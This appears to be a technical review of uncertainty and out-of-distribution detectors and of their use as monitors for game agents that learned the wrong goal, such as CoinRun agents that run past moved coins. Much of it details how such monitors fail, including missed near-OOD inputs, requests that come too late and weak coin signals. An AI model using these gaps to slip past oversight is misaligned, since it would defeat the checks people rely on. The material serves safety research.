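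Setting a threshold for a low false positive rate also requires plenty of held-out data. With 1,000 held-out inputs, a 1% threshold depends on the ten highest scores, and the real false positive rate will typically be between 0.7% and 1.3%. That range assumes that ordinary inputs in deployment resemble the held-out ones. Familiar data alone can't show how many bad cases the threshold will catch.

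An agent produces a score at every step, so false alarms accumulate over a run. If each step has a 1% chance of a false alarm and the steps are independent, about 63% of ordinary 100-step runs will raise at least one. Successive screens in a game are similar, so the steps are not independent and the real figure would be lower. Designers can set the threshold from the highest score in each ordinary run, which avoids this calculation.

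### Ambiguous inputs and harmless novelty

A score based on entropy mixes two kinds of uncertainty. If the model has many plausible sets of weights ω after seeing the data D, the entropy H of its average prediction for the label Y splits into

$$H[Y\mid x,D]=I[Y;\omega\mid x,D]+\mathbb{E}_{\omega}\,H[Y\mid x,\omega].$$

The first term on the right measures disagreement between the sets of weights, and the second measures their average uncertainty. If every set of weights gives an ambiguous digit a 50% chance of being a 3 and a 50% chance of being an 8, the total entropy is 0.69, all from the second term. If half the sets give an unfamiliar image a 100% chance of being a 3 and the other half give it a 100% chance of being an 8, the total is again 0.69, but all of it comes from the first term.

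Mukhoti and colleagues point out that SNGP could in theory separate the terms by sampling logits, but this would require a model of how the classes' logits vary together, which SNGP lacks. DUQ has a geometric version of the problem. If two class centers are 4 apart, an ambiguous input halfway between them is 2 from each. An unfamiliar input on the far side of one center, also 2 from it, gets the same score.

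This confusion can waste the effort of people who handle the flags. Mukhoti and colleagues tested it by training digit classifiers from a pool of 1,000 clear and 60,000 ambiguous digits. Each classifier started with 20 labeled digits and repeatedly received labels for the five it scored as most uncertain. When DDU's density was the measure of uncertainty, accuracy reached 70% after 240 labels. With softmax entropy, it never rose much above 50%. SNGP and DUQ also did significantly worse than DDU.

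The split between noise and ignorance is also a modeling convention, according to *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026), because the same variation can count as either, depending on the features and the type of model. For example, a blurred digit may be inherently ambiguous in the small images one network receives but clear in the larger images another receives.

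Density can separate ambiguous inputs from unfamiliar ones, but it can't show whether an unfamiliar input is harmful. Suppose one feature records the coin's displacement and another records the background color, and both vary independently and by the same amount in training. A shift of five standard deviations in either feature gives a squared Mahalanobis distance of 25. Lowering the threshold would catch smaller displacements of the coin but also flag smaller changes in color.

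## How well distance-aware classifiers detect unfamiliar inputs

Most tests of distance-aware networks use image classifiers. Researchers commonly train a network on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of animals and vehicles, and check whether its scores separate CIFAR-10 photographs from images in other datasets. SVHN, a set of house numbers from street photographs, usually serves as the far-OOD set. CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, which contain similar small photographs of other everyday things, serve as near-OOD sets. The near-OOD results matter more for goal misgeneralization, although even these photographs have new subjects, which is a larger change than moving the coin in CoinRun.

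The labels are partly a convention. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier measured distances between image sets with CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, and found that images of house numbers were a moderate distance from the CIFAR photographs.

### Two moons

Liu and colleagues introduced SNGP with the two moons problem, in which the training points of two classes form interlocking crescents in a plane. They trained four versions of a six-layer residual network and mapped each version's confidence across the plane, including a region of unfamiliar points away from both crescents.

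| Version | Features | Confidence away from the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Plain network | Unfamiliar points close to familiar ones | High |
| Spectral normalization only | Smooth, with better separation | High |
| Gaussian process layer only | Unfamiliar points close to familiar ones | Still high in places, especially near the unfamiliar points |
| Both (SNGP) | Smooth, with better separation | Low |

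Neither change was enough by itself. The ordinary output layer stayed confident far from the decision boundary, and the Gaussian process could not make up for collapsed features. The plain version already had residual connections, so those alone did not prevent collapse here.

The problem suits the method unusually well because in this plane, unlike in photographs, the straight-line distance that spectral normalization preserves is exactly what makes a point unfamiliar. The plots of the features are only illustrations, because they come from t-SNE, which draws high-dimensional data in two dimensions and can distort distances.

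### SNGP on photographs

On photographs, the same four-way comparison came out differently. These are the AUROCs that Liu and colleagues report for networks trained on CIFAR-10:

| Version | House numbers (far-OOD) | CIFAR-100 (near-OOD) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.946 | 0.893 |
| Spectral normalization only | 0.945 | 0.894 |
| Gaussian process layer only | 0.964 | 0.902 |
| Both (SNGP) | 0.960 | 0.902 |

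Normalization alone made almost no difference. The whole improvement came from the Gaussian process layer, and adding normalization to it left near-OOD detection unchanged and made far-OOD detection very slightly worse. For networks trained on CIFAR-100, normalization did help a little. Adding it to the Gaussian process layer raised the AUROC against images of house numbers from 0.835 to 0.846.

On CIFAR-10, the version with only a Gaussian process layer did as well as the full method, although the two moons results suggested it would fail. Perhaps these networks had little collapse to prevent, or the loose bound that Liu and colleagues used for photographs did little to prevent it. In any case, the near-OOD gain is small. The plain network ranked 10.7% of pairs of familiar and unfamiliar images in the wrong order, compared with 9.8% for SNGP.

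### Replacing the Gaussian process with a density score

Mukhoti and colleagues asked whether SNGP needs its special output layer. They tested DDU, which keeps spectral normalization but uses feature density as its score. They compared it with several alternatives on CIFAR-10, using a large residual network called Wide-ResNet-28-10, and averaged the results over 25 training runs. The ensemble in the table averages the predictions of five separately trained networks, so it takes about five times as much compute to train and run as a single network.

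| Method | House numbers (far-OOD) | CIFAR-100 (near-OOD) | Tiny-ImageNet (near-OOD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network, softmax entropy | 0.944 | 0.894 | 0.884 |
| DUQ | 0.937 | 0.859 | 0.868 |
| SNGP | 0.940 | 0.911 | 0.900 |
| DDU | 0.979 | 0.913 | 0.911 |
| Ensemble of five networks | 0.977 | 0.921 | 0.901 |

DDU matched the ensemble while using a single network. SNGP was better than the plain network on near-OOD images but no better on house numbers, where its results also varied most between runs. DUQ did worse than the plain network on all three sets.

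A classifier with an AUROC above 0.9 can still miss many unfamiliar images. If the scores of familiar and unfamiliar images followed two bell curves of equal width, DDU's AUROC on house numbers would correspond to detecting about 89% of unfamiliar images while wrongly flagging 5% of familiar ones. Its AUROC on CIFAR-100 would correspond to detecting about 61% at the same false positive rate. These conversions are rough because real scores don't follow bell curves exactly.

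The plain network, SNGP, DDU and the ensemble all did worse when the training set was CIFAR-100. Against Tiny-ImageNet, DDU had an AUROC of 0.831, the ensemble 0.830, the plain network 0.815 and SNGP 0.789.

In *Function Space Diversity for Uncertainty Prediction via Repulsive Last-Layer Ensembles*, Steger, Knoll and colleagues (2024) independently reproduced DDU's advantage on far-OOD inputs but not on near-OOD inputs. They trained the same type of network ten times on CIFAR-10. DDU raised the AUROC from 0.935 to 0.986 on house numbers and from 0.892 to 0.976 on photographs of textures. On the near-OOD datasets, DDU scored 0.890 on CIFAR-100, compared with 0.897 for the plain network's softmax entropy, and the two were about equal on Tiny-ImageNet.

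With CIFAR-100 as the training set, DDU's AUROC in the rerun was 0.999 on random noise but 0.541 on Tiny-ImageNet, barely above chance and 29 percentage points below the original result. Steger and colleagues suggest that near-OOD images share features with the training images, so density alone may not separate them. That doesn't explain why the two papers' results differ. One possible reason is that CIFAR-100 has only 500 training images per class, too few to determine a covariance matrix for 640 features, so the result may depend heavily on how each implementation compensates for the shortage.

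Other distance scores also tend to do better on far-OOD images than on near-OOD ones. In *Covariance Last-Layer Ensembles*, Gillis and Spadon (2026) compared several scores on a single ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. The Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.920 on far-OOD images and 0.820 on near-OOD ones. The probability of the most likely class did worse on far-OOD images (0.909) but better on the harder near-OOD ones (0.859). A nearest-neighbor score beat both, with 0.934 on far-OOD images and 0.887 on near-OOD ones.

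Steger and colleagues improved near-OOD detection by giving the network examples of unfamiliar images. They attached ten output layers to one encoder and trained them to disagree about unlabeled photographs from another dataset. When these photographs came from CIFAR-100, the AUROC rose from 0.893 to 0.915 for Tiny-ImageNet and from 0.935 to 0.963 for house numbers. But training the layers to disagree about house numbers raised the AUROC to 0.991 for other house numbers and lowered it from 0.897 to 0.868 for CIFAR-100 and from 0.900 to 0.833 for photographs of places.

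### Calibration under gradual change

An AUROC for unfamiliar images doesn't measure whether the classifier's answers are right. Suppose that fog lowers a classifier's accuracy from 95% to 60% but moves the features only slightly, while a color tint moves the features a long way without causing errors. A distance score would flag the tinted photographs and pass the foggy ones, even though it could still have an excellent AUROC on house numbers.

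Postels and colleagues tested whether uncertainty rises as accuracy falls, which they call calibration. They applied increasingly severe artificial corruptions to images and ran DUQ, SNGP, DDU and other methods that need only one pass through a network. They also adapted the methods to label every pixel of a street scene, using corrupted photographs from Cityscapes and more realistic changes of conditions in CARLA, a driving simulator. The methods scaled to these larger tasks and detected out-of-distribution images well, but their calibration under gradual change was poor enough that Postels and colleagues question their practical use.

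This criticism matters for goal monitoring because the score must also track what the system does, and new artwork can change the distance far more than moving the coin does.

Even on familiar photographs, SNGP's confidence sometimes matches its accuracy poorly. In experiments by Steger and colleagues, SNGP reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 2.3 to 1.3 percentage points on CIFAR-10, but increased it from 6.8 to 9.5 on CIFAR-100.

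Postels and colleagues also varied how strongly each method regularizes its features to preserve distance or information. For some methods, regularization strength correlated only weakly with OOD detection and calibration. We would expect a stronger correlation if these methods worked mainly by preserving distance. But this evidence isn't decisive. Too much regularization can damage the classifier, and if performance rises and then falls as regularization increases, the overall correlation can be weak. Regularization strength is also an imperfect measure of how well a trained network preserves distance.

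### What spectral normalization adds

Most of the benefit that SNGP is designed to get from normalization may come from residual connections. Charpentier and colleagues compared encoders with no constraint, with residual connections, and with both residual connections and a Lipschitz constraint. They used two kinds of uncertainty layer, the Gaussian process from DUE and a density model called NatPN. Combining the two constraints reduced feature collapse, but they credit most of the reduction to the residual connections. The combination also improved OOD detection on simple tasks such as handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, but it made no significant difference on CIFAR-100 or on Camelyon, a set of microscope images of tissue.

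Steger and colleagues tested the effect of normalization by training ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 without it and with it at bounds of 3 and 7. The table gives AUROCs averaged over five runs.

| Method | Bound | CIFAR-100 (near-OOD) | Tiny-ImageNet (near-OOD) | House numbers (far-OOD) | Textures (far-OOD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | None | 0.884 | 0.883 | 0.945 | 0.904 |
| Plain network | 3 | 0.884 | 0.883 | 0.941 | 0.902 |
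| DDU | None | 0.890 | 0.892 | 0.936 | 0.956 |
| DDU | 3 | 0.890 | 0.892 | 0.946 | 0.956 |
| DDU | 7 | 0.890 | 0.892 | 0.948 | 0.957 |
| SNGP | None | 0.865 | 0.839 | 0.870 | 0.982 |
| SNGP | 3 | 0.884 | 0.880 | 0.942 | 0.961 |
| SNGP | 7 | 0.865 | 0.839 | 0.863 | 0.982 |

For the plain network and DDU, normalization made no measurable difference on near-OOD images and a difference of at most about one percentage point on far-OOD images. Steger and colleagues also found that it had little effect on their own method. They conclude that it is reasonable to add uncertainty scores to existing residual networks, even ones trained without normalization.

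SNGP is an exception. A bound of 3 raised its AUROC by seven percentage points on house numbers and by four on Tiny-ImageNet, but lowered it by two on textures. A bound of 7 had almost no effect, probably because few of the weight matrices were large enough to need rescaling.

Even with the better bound, SNGP matched but did not beat the plain network on near-OOD images and house numbers. Normalization seems to have offset the loss in performance that the Gaussian process layer had caused. In Liu and colleagues' ablation, however, that layer helped without normalization. Differences in training may explain the conflict. Liu and colleagues trained the encoder together with the Gaussian process, while Steger and colleagues used the same pretrained encoder for SNGP as for the other methods. In Charpentier and colleagues' experiments, joint training did better on most measures than fitting an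 uncertainty layer to a fixed encoder.

Gillis and Spadon ran a similar ablation on a small convolutional network that originally had no residual connections. They trained it on five of the CIFAR-10 classes, using the other five as near-OOD images and house numbers as far-OOD images. They then fixed the encoder and tried two scores on it. The first measured disagreement among an ensemble of 32 output layers, which were trained to classify the images while keeping their weights different from one another. For the second, which used no labels, they looked for 32 directions in feature space along which the training features were close to zero, and flagged an input if its features extended far along those directions.

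| Encoder | Accuracy | Ensemble, near-OOD | Ensemble, far-OOD | Label-free, near-OOD | Label-free, far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 80.2% | 0.637 | 0.676 | 0.456 | 0.305 |
| With normalization | 81.1% | 0.638 | 0.641 | 0.473 | 0.315 |
| With normalization and a residual connection | 84.0% | 0.659 | 0.737 | 0.505 | 0.202 |

Normalization alone did not help the ensemble. Its far-OOD score fell, but by less than the variation between runs. Adding a residual connection as well improved detection, mostly on far-OOD images. The experiment didn't test a residual connection without normalization, so it's unclear whether both were necessary. Accuracy also rose by almost four percentage points, so better features in general might explain some of the improvement in detection.

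The label-free score stayed far below chance on house numbers, so it usually rated them as more familiar than new photographs from the training classes. Gillis and Spadon attribute part of the problem to the length of the feature vector, because a long vector can extend far along the chosen directions even when it points in an ordinary direction. Dividing the score by the vector's length raised near-OOD AUROC by 16 to 18 percentage points on each of four networks. On far-OOD images, it raised AUROC from 0.677 to 0.872 for a ResNet-18 but lowered it from 0.794 to 0.300 for a Wide ResNet, whose original score had relied on vector length to detect house numbers.

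Gillis and Spadon conclude that the label-free score depends on the quality of the features rather than on smoothness. Their best evidence is that replacing the small network with a Wide ResNet, which was 93.5% accurate, raised the far-OOD AUROC from 0.223 to 0.792. The Wide ResNet also has residual connections, which complicates the comparison, but adding a residual connection to the small network had not produced a similar improvement. On near-OOD images, the score stayed close to chance even with the Wide ResNet.

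Gillis and Spadon also compared four Wide ResNets of the same design, one with ordinary training and three with adversarial training, which teaches a network to resist tiny, deliberately chosen pixel changes and makes its response smoother. The ensemble's AUROC on house numbers was 0.922 with the ordinary network and between 0.836 and 0.875 with the others. The label-free score's AUROC fell from 0.839 to between 0.509 and 0.622. Adversarial training also lowered accuracy by at least five percentage points, so the worse detection may have come from poorer features, as Gillis and Spadon acknowledge. Smoothness also corresponds only to the upper bi-Lipschitz bound, not to the lower one that prevents collapse.

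### Pretrained image models

Better pretraining can help more than any constraint in these experiments. Charpentier and colleagues trained DUE on CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-50 encoder. Its average detection score over five unfamiliar datasets was 81.7% with an encoder pretrained on CIFAR-100 alone and 90.2% with one pretrained on ImageNet, a much larger dataset. NatPN's score rose from 76.9% to 89.1%. These averages mix near-OOD and far-OOD images. One of the five datasets, STL-10, also takes its photographs from ImageNet, so the ImageNet-pretrained encoder may already have seen some of the "unfamiliar" images.

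Large pretrained models still vary widely in how well a distance score works on their features. In *Dissecting Mahalanobis*, Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2025) tested Mahalanobis scores on publicly available image models and found that the scores were not universally reliable. They report the false positive rate at a true positive rate of 95%, which by the usual convention is the share of unfamiliar images that a detector misses when its threshold accepts 95% of familiar ones. The table shows three of the 15 models in their main comparison, all vision transformers. ImageNet-21k is a larger version of ImageNet with about 21,000 categories.

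| Model | Plain distance | Relative distance | Plain distance, features scaled to length 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large ViT, pretrained on ImageNet-21k and fine-tuned on ImageNet | 25.3% | 26.9% | 28.2% |
| ViT, ImageNet-21k only | 53.2% | 39.8% | 57.7% |
| EVA02, ImageNet-21k only | 56.5% | 36.7% | 50.6% |
| Average of all 15 models | 41.5% | 37.5% | 39.2% |

The relative distance beat the plain distance on average, especially for models not fine-tuned on ImageNet, and did so consistently on NINCO, a set of photographs that benchmarks usually count as near-OOD. The table's averages cover five sets, from near-OOD photographs to textures, so they don't show how much of the remaining error comes from near-OOD images.

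Scaling every feature vector to length 1 helped some models and hurt others. Janiak and colleagues therefore tried a more flexible version, which replaces the feature vector z with

$$\phi_\beta(z)=\frac{z}{\|z\|^{\beta}}.$$

With β = 0 the vector doesn't change, and with β = 1 its length becomes 1. With β = 0.5, vectors of length 4 and 9 are rescaled to lengths 2 and 3, so differences in length shrink without disappearing. The best β varied greatly between models and between unfamiliar sets. Predicting β from the geometry of the familiar features, after calibrating the prediction on other unfamiliar sets, lowered the average error of the plain distance from 41.5% to 37.5%. The relative distance had the same average error without requiring a prediction of β.

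Neither accuracy nor the average separation between familiar and unfamiliar features reliably predicted how well a model's features supported detection. Models that were more than ten percentage points more accurate were often no better at detection, which limits how far Gillis and Spadon's link between detection and accuracy extends beyond small networks. For the ViT trained only on ImageNet-21k, Janiak and colleagues got the best detection when they used only the half of the feature directions with the least variance, so a method that discards those directions as noise would lose the most useful signal.

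The best predictor they found combines two properties of the familiar features. The first is local intrinsic dimension, which measures how many directions the data spread in around a typical point. If r₁ to r_k are the distances from a point to its k nearest neighbors, the estimate is

$$\mathrm{LID}_k=-\left[\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\log\frac{r_j}{r_k}\right]^{-1}.$$

On a flat sheet, doubling the radius around a point brings in about four times as many neighbors, so the estimated dimension is near 2. In a solid volume, it brings in eight times as many, so the estimate is near 3. The second property is how quickly the variance within classes falls from one feature direction to the next, measured as the slope of a straight line fitted to the logarithms of the variances, sorted from largest to smallest.

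Across models, the product of the two had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the detection performance of the plain Mahalanobis distance and 0.72 with that of the relative distance. Detection tended to be better when the product was closer to zero. Someone could calculate the product before deployment, without any unfamiliar images, and avoid relying on a distance score where it is likely to fail.

The explanation for the correlation is less convincing. Janiak and colleagues argue that features with few local dimensions need tight classes, with a steep slope, while features with many can work with a shallower one. But the product is closest to zero when the dimension is low and the slope is shallow, which their argument implies is a bad combination. They also chose this product after examining many measures on the same models, so the correlation may be weaker on new models.

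Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier had less success when they used geometry to choose between scores. Their shortlists worked well when they transferred the predictor from VGG-13 to ResNet-18, but were only about as good as random shortlists of the same size for 47 ImageNet models and for fine-tuned vision transformers. For convolutional networks trained from scratch, scores based on the network's outputs were strongest on near-OOD images, and scores based on feature geometry became more competitive on images farther from the training data. Fine-tuned vision transformers did not follow this pattern, and no single family of scores was best for them on near-OOD images.

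## Tests on game-playing agents that learned the wrong goal

Detecting goal misgeneralization is harder than detecting photographs of new things, because the agent can go wrong in a scene that looks almost entirely familiar. To test detectors on this problem, Trinh and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun levels with the coin at the right-hand wall. They then moved the coin and let the agent ask for help whenever a detector's score crossed a threshold.

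### Asking an expert for help

The researchers trained two agents with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The weak agent trained only on levels with the coin at the wall. The expert trained on levels with the coin in random places and stood in for a human supervisor. The weak agent then played 1,000 levels with moved coins. Whenever it requested help, the expert chose its action for that step.

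The agent received a reward of 10 if it got the coin in a run and 0 otherwise. Helping the agent takes a supervisor's time, but how much that matters varies between applications, so Trinh and colleagues left it out of the reward. They plotted the average reward against the share of steps on which the agent asked for help. One rule is better than another if it leads to a higher average reward at the same rate of asking.

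The first tests compared five rules for when the agent should ask for help, all based on its output. Under two of them, the agent asked when its most likely move had a low probability or a low logit, respectively. Two others applied the same tests to the move the agent actually picked, which can differ because it picks moves at random according to their probabilities. Under the fifth, the agent asked when the entropy of the probabilities was high. All five rules did better than no help, even when the agent rarely asked, and they did not differ significantly from each other.

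A threshold that would flag 20% of steps on ordinary levels flagged almost 20% on levels with moved coins, and the same was true of other thresholds. This suggests that the scores had almost the same distribution on both kinds of level. If so, their AUROC for distinguishing steps on one kind from steps on the other would be close to 0.5, although an average over all steps could hide a few informative ones.

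The agent asked for help most often at the right-hand wall, after it had passed the coin, and rarely when it met the coin partway through the level. Trinh and colleagues suggest that the agent may realize at the wall that there is no coin to find. That fits poorly with their later conclusion that the agent's features don't represent the coin. A simpler explanation is that in training the level ended as soon as the agent reached the coin at the wall, so it never learned what to do there if the level continued. It can keep moving right when it meets a coin partway through.

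### Deep SVDD and the random baseline

Because the action-based rules reacted too late, Trinh and colleagues tried Deep SVDD, a detector that looks for unusual observations. It trains a separate network φ to place ordinary inputs close to a fixed center c. Leaving out a penalty on large weights, training minimizes

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\|\phi(x_i)-c\|^2,$$

and the score of a new input x is its distance from the center, ‖φ(x) − c‖. One version used raw game frames as inputs, and another used the features from the weak agent's penultimate layer.

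The Deep SVDD objective rewards feature collapse. A network that mapped every input to the center c would have zero loss and give every input the same score. Practical versions restrict the network to rule out that exact solution, but the objective still doesn't train the encoder to preserve distance. Poor results from Deep SVDD are therefore only weak evidence against a detector with a distance-preserving encoder.

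The version that used the agent's features clearly beat the action-based rules, while the version that used raw frames barely did. Trinh and colleagues suggest that raw frames worked less well because the coin takes up too few pixels compared with the background, the ground and the monsters. But the version that used features didn't detect the coin either. It asked for help throughout the level, and the researchers found no correlation between its requests and the appearance of a coin.

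A random baseline, which asked for help with a fixed probability at every step, significantly outperformed the action-based rules and did about as well as Deep SVDD. Trinh and colleagues suspect this is because it spread its requests over the level, so the expert could guide the agent before it made a mistake. For example, an agent that spends ten steps near a coin and asks for help on 20% of steps at random has an 89% chance of getting help at least once while it is there, whereas a rule that makes most of its requests at the wall asks too late.

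Comparing the detectors with no help is a weak test of detection, because handing some moves to a better player should raise the score no matter when it happens. The random baseline is a fairer comparison, and none of the detectors clearly beat it.

### Policies trained on the test levels

To find out how much better a rule could do, Trinh and colleagues trained two more policies directly on levels with moved coins. At each step, these policies chose between the weak agent's action and the expert's. A real monitor would have no access to the test levels, so these policies serve only as upper bounds. Both did far better than the detectors and the random baseline, and they also outperformed the expert playing alone.

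The two policies received different inputs and asked for help at different times:

| Input to the policy | Requests with the coin present | Requests with the coin absent |
|---|---|---|
| Raw game frames | 11.4% of steps | 0% of steps |
| The weak agent's features | 6.1% of steps | 13.4% of steps |

The policy given frames asked for help consistently when a coin appeared in the middle of the level. The policy given features tended to ask near ledges, where the expert could decide whether to jump and how far. Many of the coins were on ledges, so this strategy raised the reward even though the policy did not locate the coin.

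Trinh and colleagues infer that the agent's features don't capture the coin's existence. The experiment better supports the weaker conclusion that the features don't make information about the coin easy to use. Once PPO has found the ledge strategy, learning to use a weak signal of the coin may add little reward. The rates of asking don't show whether the features capture the coin's existence, because other things also change when a coin comes into view, such as the agent's progress through the level.

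A more direct test would compare the features of two frames that differ only in the coin, or train a simple classifier to predict the coin's position from the features. Trinh and colleagues report neither test. They also examined only the penultimate layer. An earlier layer may have kept information that later layers lost, as happened in VGG-16 on Dirty-MNIST.

Other evidence suggests that the agents Langosco and colleagues trained retained some information about the coin, since they did not ignore coins entirely. A research summary from MATS, a fellowship program for AI safety researchers, describes a maze-solving network with eleven channels that track the goal's location. But that information is more useful to an agent in a maze than to one in CoinRun, where moving right always led to the coin.

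When Shah and colleagues varied the training levels slightly, placing coins uniformly in the rightmost 20% of the level, the agent learned to pursue coins anywhere in the level. To do that, the network must represent the coin's position somewhere. Such training would improve the features that a monitor reads, but it would also largely remove the wrong goal that the monitor is meant to detect.

### The elapsed-time rule

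In a follow-up study by Czempin, Trinh and colleagues, the expert took control for the rest of the level once the agent asked for help. The random baseline decided once, at the start of each level, whether to ask. Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* summarizes the results but lists the paper as under submission in 2026, so the full details are not public.

Two simple methods did best. One had the agent ask for help when its most likely move had a low probability. The other, a random baseline, had it ask with the same small probability at every step. Deep SVDD and an ensemble did not beat this baseline. The differences were fairly small, with average returns in Plaut's chart ranging from roughly 8.2 to 9.6 out of 10.

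Plaut explains the second method as a heuristic based on elapsed time, in which an agent that has worked on a level for a while without solving it should probably ask for help. The rule has no clock, but longer runs give it more chances to ask. If the probability of asking is q at each step, the probability of having asked by step t is

$$1-(1-q)^t.$$

Suppose q is 0.5%. A run in which the agent gets the coin after 50 steps has a 22% chance of a request. If the agent misses the coin and is still at the wall after 500 steps, the chance is 92%. The rule therefore calls the expert in most failed runs and only a minority of successful ones, without detecting anything unusual about the level.

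Trinh and colleagues' random baseline used nearly the same rule, but the expert helped for only one step at a time. If the expert keeps control after a request, even a late request can succeed because the expert can go back for the coin. This may also explain why the action-based rule, whose requests had mostly come at the wall, did better in the follow-up.

Plaut points out that the elapsed-time rule works only because reaching the wall does no harm in CoinRun. If the wall killed the agent after 100 steps, a rule with q at 0.5% would have called the expert in time in only 39% of levels. Plaut suggests testing detectors on a version of CoinRun in which the agent dies if it achieves the wrong goal.

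### Other games and robots

A larger comparison found similar weaknesses in detectors, which makes it less likely that the CoinRun results are specific to one game. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) tested 23 methods in 19 environments, including video games, grid worlds and robot tasks. It subtracted a penalty for each step under the expert's control and averaged performance over a range of penalties. Its version of CoinRun moves from easy levels to hard ones instead of moving the coin, so it tests lost skill rather than a wrong goal.

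No method was best in more than three of the 19 environments. Asking at random, with a well-chosen probability, beat more sophisticated methods in several of them. Rules based on the agent's output significantly outperformed Deep SVDD in ten environments. Deep SVDD did better in a grid world with lava, where a version that combined the agent's features with its action probabilities came close to the upper bound.

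Danesh and colleagues also trained upper-bound policies on the test environments. In 15 of the 19 environments, policies that received raw observations outperformed those that received only the agent's features or action probabilities. They conclude that an agent trained only to act alone doesn't acquire easily extractable information about its own uncertainty. This finding agrees with the CoinRun results and doesn't depend on how a single policy behaved near ledges.

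They also developed a way to choose a threshold without using the test environment or the real expert. They use a deliberately undertrained agent as the weak agent on the training levels and the fully trained agent as the expert, then deploy the threshold that works best for this pair. Choosing thresholds with the real test conditions brought little improvement in most environments, but CoinRun was one of two notable exceptions.

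In *OOD-RL-Bench*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) measured how quickly detectors react to faults. They trained an agent to land a simulated spacecraft and introduced faults, such as noisy sensors or a stuck engine, a third of the way through each 500-step run. They compared each score after the fault with a score from the same moment of a normal run. The table shows four of their eight detectors, averaged over nine kinds of fault. The maximum delay is 334 steps, which means the detector never reacted.

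| Detector | What it measures | AUROC | False positive rate at 95% recall | Average delay in steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamics model | Error in predicting the next state | 0.874 | 37.8% | 272 |
| Time-series features | Unusual patterns over a window of steps | 0.839 | 38.4% | 49 |
| Mahalanobis distance | Distance from normal data | 0.649 | 74.3% | 109 |
| Lyapunov divergence | How fast nearby trajectories separate | 0.539 | 74.2% | 262 |

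The detector with the best AUROC was the slowest to give a warning. Its threshold was the highest score on held-out normal data, so most faulty steps scored higher than typical normal steps but didn't reach the threshold. A good AUROC therefore doesn't guarantee a warning in time to act. The Mahalanobis distance used recorded flight data rather than a network's features, so its poor result doesn't show how well it would work with a distance-preserving encoder.

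The Lyapunov detector had a high AUROC before Mittag and colleagues controlled for time. Its score changed during normal runs, so it separated early steps from late ones rather than normal steps from faulty ones. A CoinRun detector could have the same problem if its score changes as the agent moves along the level. Comparing moved-coin frames only with ordinary frames from the same stage of a level would help rule this out.

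Detectors can react early when the whole task is unfamiliar. *Generative Control as Optimization* (2026) trained a robot controller on one set of tasks and tested it on another, a much larger change than a moved coin. A detector based on the controller's internal optimization had an AUROC of 0.93 and flagged 84% of unfamiliar cases while accepting 90% of familiar ones. Stopping at the first flag would have saved an average of 44% of the time in unfamiliar runs.

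A robot's progress through its task is another possible signal. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026) studies robot models that turn images and instructions into actions. Its detector needed only familiar data and had average AUROCs between about 0.79 and 0.90 on three tasks. In CoinRun, however, a measure of progress learned from ordinary levels would probably keep rising as the agent ran past the coin, because getting closer to the wall always counted as progress in training. The measure would reveal a problem only once the agent got stuck.

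### Whether spectral normalization would have helped

If the weak agent's features dropped the coin, a constraint on the encoder might have kept it. But spectral normalization preserves the pixel distance between images, and moving the coin changes few pixels. Neither Trinh and colleagues nor Danesh and colleagues give the coin's size in pixels, so the following estimate relies on assumed sizes.

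Suppose a frame is 64 by 64 pixels and a coin covers 4 by 4. Moving the coin changes 16 pixels where it was and 16 where it is now, or 0.8% of the frame's 4,096 pixels. Suppose also that an ordinary new frame differs from its closest match in the training data by 1,000 pixels on average, with a standard deviation of 150, because the backgrounds, ground and monsters are different. If all changed pixels change by the same amount, moving the coin increases the distance to the closest match from √1000 to √1032, or by 1.6%.

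The extra 32 pixels are only 0.21 standard deviations of the ordinary variation. If that variation follows a bell curve, a detector based on pixel distance would have an AUROC of about 0.56. With a threshold that flags 5% of ordinary frames, it would catch about 8% of frames with moved coins. An AUROC of 0.9 would require a standard deviation of about 18 pixels instead of 150. A larger coin of 8 by 8 pixels would raise the AUROC to only about 0.73.

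An encoder that preserved pixel distance perfectly would leave this signal just as weak. A monitor needs an encoder that discards the background but keeps information about the coin, and neither spectral normalization nor the training reward favors an encoder that does both.

The estimate assumes that the monitor weights all pixels equally. The Mahalanobis distance doesn't, so it could detect a moved coin if one direction in feature space encoded the gap between the coin and the wall. That gap is hard to compute from single pixels, because a coin can appear at many places on the screen as the agent nears the end of an ordinary level, and only a coin without a wall beside it is new. The encoder would have to learn how the positions of the coin and wall are related, and spectral normalization doesn't ensure that it will.

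A constrained encoder might still do better than the one Trinh and colleagues tested, if it kept even a little information about the coin. Testing this would only require training the same agent with and without the constraint and comparing how well a distance score detects moved coins.

No published experiment appears to have tested an SNGP-type encoder on goal misgeneralization. The closest work applies related methods to other kinds of unfamiliar input. In *Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning*, Charpentier, Senanayake and colleagues (2022) added one Gaussian process per action to an agent that predicts the future reward of each action. All of the Gaussian processes used the features from the agent's encoder.

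They argue that this design should give high uncertainty in environments very different from the training environment. They test it with completely random observations and with disturbances to the agent's observations, its actions or the physics of the environment. None of these tests separates an intended goal from a proxy. They also note a tension between being uncertain in new environments and performing well in them, and propose that uncertainty should rise where the agent fails to generalize. That proposal is hard to apply to an agent that runs skillfully past the coin, because only its goal has failed to generalize.

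Nasvytis and colleagues introduced the detector DEXTER in 2024. According to Mittag and colleagues, it extracts time-series features from the observations and passes them to an isolation forest, a set of random decision trees that scores a point as unusual if a few splits are enough to separate it from the rest. DEXTER doesn't constrain the agent's encoder.

### What an agent can do with a flag

Once a monitor raises a flag, the agent can ask for help, stop, or switch to a fallback policy known to be safe. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2025) studied a theoretical guarantee for avoiding catastrophe by asking a mentor, and a follow-up with Liévano-Karim proved a version for environments where mistakes can be permanent and the agent can't start again.

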